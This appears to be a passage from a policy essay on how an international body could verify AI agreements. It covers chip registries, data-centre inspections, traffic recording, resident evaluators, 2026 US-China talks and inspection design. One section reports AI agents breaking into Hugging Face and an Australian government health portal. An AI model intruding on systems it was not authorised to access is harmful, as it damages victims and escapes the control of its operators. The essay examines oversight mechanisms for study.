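Registering chips is mostly bookkeeping. A few companies design and manufacture nearly all advanced AI chips, so they could report each serial number when a chip leaves the factory, and owners could report every later sale or move. Inspectors would then compare the list with what is in the building. They wouldn't have to count everything. If 1 percent of the listed chips were missing from a large site, a random sample of 300 would include at least one missing chip with probability

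1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

A missing chip might only be in a repair shop, but the inspectors would know what to ask about.

There is no international registry, but enforcing export controls already involves some similar checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, along with checks on whether a buyer's stated use fits its line of business. Auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer would be new, but possible with existing frameworks or technology. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement could use. This makes technical sense but is politically awkward, because China is the main target of American chip controls and may not accept the same equipment as a neutral safety measure.

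Inspectors could also start visiting data centres now. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that inspections take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues, who judge that the most demanding audits, which combine short-notice visits, tests on samples of hardware and continuous monitoring, are "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

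Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder, because a rack of chips looks the same whether it is training a banned model or serving a chatbot. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, which could certify what each chip has run. Two use separate devices attached to the chips, for example to record network traffic. The other three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower protection programmes. Inspectors could also rerun a small part of a declared job and check whether the results match.

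Using several methods protects against the failure of any one. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the six had a 40 percent chance of revealing a violation, independently of the others. Together they would have about a 95 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.6⁶). If only three of them worked, the chance would be 78 percent. The second case is closer to the present, since Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies still need to be built or stress-tested.

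Another obstacle is that neither side would trust the other's processors to do the recording. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. The recordings would be raw evidence of what the chips were used for, and inspectors would still have to compare them with the declared work. The method does not cover undeclared chips.

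Resident evaluators would work inside the companies, where they could watch how staff train and test a model instead of inferring it from the hardware. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a good precedent. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside a rocket-motor plant in Utah, for up to 13 years. They checked what left the gates without first having to accuse anyone of a violation.

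| Method | What it can establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Simple in principle; no international registry |
| Video and on-site inspection | Whether declared chips are in place | Usable now |
| Audits of cloud companies | Which customers get how much compute | New, but possible with existing tools |
| Network recording | Whether a site's traffic fits its declared work | Proposed designs |
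| Records made by the chips | What each chip has run | Needs development and testing |
| Resident evaluators | How a developer trains and tests models | Companies have pledged access |

A body that opened next year could therefore check the location of declared chips much better than it could check what those chips run. A limit on the size of training runs depends mostly on checking what the chips run.

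### Companies and governments in 2026

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Automated research here means AI systems doing the work of developing better AI. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes the letter and recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also wants countries with national AI institutes to work together on the technical capacity for verification.

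Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

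Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company would adopt evaluators with the same level of access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan. In November, Amodei followed up with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation and lists voluntary actions by Anthropic.

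Companies have offered outsiders closer access than any government has. But the offer is voluntary, and a company could withdraw it. An evaluator who satisfies the American public might not satisfy Chinese officials, who would want a say in choosing evaluators and a right to see their findings. Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on selling China advanced chips. China would therefore be accepting inspections from countries openly trying to keep it behind.

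On 23 September, Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press. The Council can order inspections, as it did in Iraq in 1991, but the United States and China can each veto a resolution.

Direct talks between the US and China have had modest results. The two governments held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that month, both announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides: the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and Beijing promised one "in November 2026".

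Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That would be useful to a future verification body, but exchanging methods falls well short of letting the other side check the results.

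UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave 27 November as the date of the next US-China dialogue on AI. As of early December, neither government appears to have confirmed that the dialogue took place or announced any results.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). No written statement from the talks included the agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). By 28 November neither government had explained how anyone would monitor it (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The lack of monitoring may partly explain why the two men could agree so quickly.

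Donald Trump's position leaves some room for a narrow agreement but very little for an international inspectorate. VOA reports that he says the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

### A hotline that nobody has used yet

The incident channel is the closest thing the U.S. and Chinese governments have to an AI verification body, and it could easily go unused. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported in mid-November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

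Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US and China would each first need domestic rules requiring their big AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during what VOA calls a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

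A government that reports such an incident admits that one of its companies lost control of a system, so it has much the same reason to keep quiet as a finance ministry that is short of dollars. Hotlines between Washington and Beijing have also failed because one side declined to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

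Washington and Moscow partly solved this problem during the Cold War. Operators sent test messages over their hotline every hour, and from 1988 a separate pair of offices exchanged routine notices of missile launches and other treaty matters. An AI channel could also carry scheduled messages, such as monthly summaries of minor incidents. A serious warning would then reach someone already on duty, and sending a message would reveal nothing by itself.

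### What AI coordination bodies have produced

Gray's advice to compare meetings with outputs is easy to apply here, because the bodies are young and publish most of what they do.

| Body | Meetings | Main outputs | Inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | Regular from 2020; joined to the OECD in 2024 | Expert reports and pilot projects | None |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Regular since November 2024 | Joint tests of models | None |
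| UN scientific panel | Members appointed in February 2026 | Scientific assessments | None |
| UN dialogue on AI governance | First held in Geneva in July 2026 | Discussion among governments | None |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Founding agreement signed in July 2026 | Too new to judge | None announced |

Canada and France led the launch of the Global Partnership on AI, the first big intergovernmental AI body, in June 2020. It had fifteen founding members, including the European Union, but China never joined. Its experts wrote reports on subjects such as data governance and the future of work. In July 2024, after four years as a separate organisation, its members merged it with the OECD's work on AI. The two groups already shared many member governments and some staff, so the merger probably reduced duplicated work.

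The network of AI safety institutes does work closer to that of a verifier. Government institutes from nine countries and the EU's AI Office launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. Several of them had already jointly tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone can download, so they did not have to ask a developer for private access. They found that small differences in method could change a score, which matters if two governments are to accept the same test. The institutes later ran joint tests on how models behave in different languages and how AI agents handle risky tasks.

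The network's members have changed its purpose somewhat. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025, and late that year the network adopted a new name centred on measurement and evaluation. Gray would probably label this "change", since the members kept meeting and testing. China is not a member, so the network can improve testing methods but can't verify an agreement between Washington and Beijing.

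The UN scientific panel has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them over American objections. The panel has since published work on AI capacity in poorer countries, so it is active. It assesses evidence but has no authority over developers or governments. Nothing announced so far suggests that China's World AI Cooperation Organization would inspect Chinese companies.

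These bodies meet regularly and produce real work, but their members have only had to share knowledge. None has had to admit foreign inspectors, and a government that is happy to write joint reports may still refuse inspections. The bodies' record may give some reason for hope about a verification body. The joint tests are the best evidence for this, because they taught people in several governments to do part of an inspector's job.

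### Consent, money, staff and alternatives

Inspections would need consent from several parties. A government must join the body and pass a law that lets inspectors in. The developer, the data centre's owner and the cloud company must also agree, and these may be three different firms, each bound by confidentiality agreements with others. If the data centre is abroad, the host country must agree too. A good treaty would secure all these permissions in advance, so that inspectors would not have to ask again before each visit.

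The United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so their membership matters far more than any other country's. A body without them could inspect its own members thoroughly and still miss nearly all frontier AI development. It might be worth having as practice, or as a way for middle powers to reassure one another, but it would not be a check on the most capable systems.

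Money should be a smaller problem than it was for the regional funds. If there were 300 registered data centres with an average of 10,000 advanced chips each, and five inspectors spent a week at each site four times a year, the inspections would take 6,000 weeks of work. With each inspector spending 30 weeks a year in the field, the body would need 200 inspectors. At 300,000 dollars each, including travel and support, they would cost 60 million dollars a year. An annual fee of 20 dollars per chip would cover this, and each chip costs around 50,000 dollars to install.

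A fee on chips would spare the body from asking parliaments for money every year, but it would come mostly from a handful of American companies, which might then expect influence over the inspectors. The fee should go into a common budget, and the companies should have no power to withhold it or choose which inspectors visit them.

Good inspectors would be harder to find than money. Most people who understand large training runs work for the companies that run them, at salaries an international organisation could not match. Inspectors on loan from governments would be cheaper, but companies would worry that they were spies. The safety institutes are the obvious place to recruit, and seconding their staff for a few years would also keep the body's skills up to date. Regular work would let the body train its own inspectors, but it would have trouble keeping good ones if it acted only on accusations.

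Members also have other ways to watch each other. A site with 100,000 advanced chips draws roughly 140 megawatts, about as much as 100,000 American homes, and governments can see its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment from space. They can also recruit informants, read company announcements and limit a rival's supply of chips. Satellites are good at finding large data centres but can't show what the chips inside are running. An inspection body would therefore be most valuable for checking how chips are used, but the methods for doing so are the least ready.

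### Scheduled checks or challenge inspections only

Suppose governments had to choose between two designs. In one, inspectors visit every registered site four times a year, test a sample of chips and compare the site's records with its declared work. In the other, members register nothing, and inspectors visit a member only after another member accuses it of a violation.

| | Scheduled checks | Challenge inspections only |
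|---|---|---|
| Consent to a visit | Given once, on joining | An accuser must come forward, and a council may vote |
| Normal workload | 1,200 visits a year in the example | Possibly none |
| Staff | Inspectors who know the sites | Experts on call, with little practice |
| Alternatives for members | Few that show what chips run | Publishing intelligence, sanctions, private warnings |
| Main weakness | Sites that nobody registered | Violations that nobody is willing to allege |

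Experience with older bodies strongly suggests that members are more likely to use a body that runs scheduled checks. Nuclear and chemical inspectors make many routine visits but have hardly used their stronger powers. The humanitarian fact-finding commission, the closest precedent for the second design, has never opened a formal enquiry.

The evidence that scheduled checks would catch a determined violator is weaker, because these checks cover only registered sites. Suppose each visit has a 30 percent chance of finding a breach at such a site. Four visits a year would then have a 76 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁴) of finding it. If 80 percent of breaches take place at registered sites, inspectors would find 61 percent of all breaches, but if only 10 percent do, they would find less than 8 percent. The lower figure is hardly better than the result for the challenge-only design, which would expose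 5 percent of breaches if one in ten led to a request and inspectors then found proof half the time.

These numbers are guesses, but the comparison shows that a designer should spend money on a nearly complete chip registry, because scheduled visits are worth little without one. The registry is easiest to build before millions more chips have changed hands.

The frequent use of routine inspections may also be a poor guide to whether governments would accept them for AI, because governments may agree to them mainly in fields where they have little to hide. Training runs are commercially secret and may soon be military secrets, so members might resist even a scheduled visit.

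An important advantage of challenge inspections is that governments could agree to them sooner, because they need no registry, little money and no foreign staff on site right away. For the same reasons, a government might agree to them without expecting to be inspected. Negotiators who can get nothing else should at least copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it.

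The best design would probably combine scheduled visits with short-notice visits to unregistered sites. The short-notice visits would not require an accusation, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency makes under its Additional Protocol. The body could also keep challenge inspections in reserve in case members later find a use for them, as OSCE members did for the Moscow Mechanism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft also pairs continuous monitoring with challenge inspections.

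### How far AI is different

AI developers might object that chemical plants and uranium are poor guides to software, and AI does change faster. A large training run can finish in a few months, so annual visits are too infrequent. One visit a year on a random date has only a 27 percent chance of falling during a 100-day run. Evenly spaced quarterly visits are 91 days apart, so at least one would always fall during the run. For runs shorter than 91 days, inspectors would need reliable records of what the chips did between visits.

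Limits on training compute also become outdated. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁴ operations today would need only 10²⁴ in two years, just within the draft treaty's limit. Members would have to keep lowering the limit, which would bring more sites under inspection, or accept that it allows more capable models each year. A treaty that had to be ratified again for every change would fail quickly. Letting a technical committee adjust the limits within bounds approved by members would work better, although governments may hesitate to give it that much power.

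The small number of developers makes inspection easier. Inspectors could get to know every frontier laboratory in the world, which chemical inspectors cannot do with factories. But the whole arrangement would depend on two countries. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, may therefore be a better comparison than the big multilateral bodies. Each side could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, and together they made 328. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even routine inspections can fall out of use, and the risk is greatest when a single dispute can end them.

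Inspectors have visited private chemical factories since the 1990s under rules that protect trade secrets, so inspecting private AI companies would not be entirely new. Private ownership also means that Anthropic and OpenAI can let evaluators in without waiting for a treaty, which was never an option with nuclear weapons. Governments could later adopt the procedures that worked. The pledges will be a good test of whether the companies can tolerate regular access. If the evaluators have reported something unwelcome and still have access after a year, the case for an international version will be much stronger.

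Governments may also find it easier to allege an AI incident than a hidden weapons programme. When an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital or government portal, it leaves traces on the victim's computers. The victim can show these to inspectors without exposing a spy, and can invite them to its site, as Ukraine invited chemical weapons experts. Even a body with no right to enter a data centre could begin by investigating such incidents at the victim's request. That would give it real cases, and let the governments it might one day inspect see how it handles evidence.
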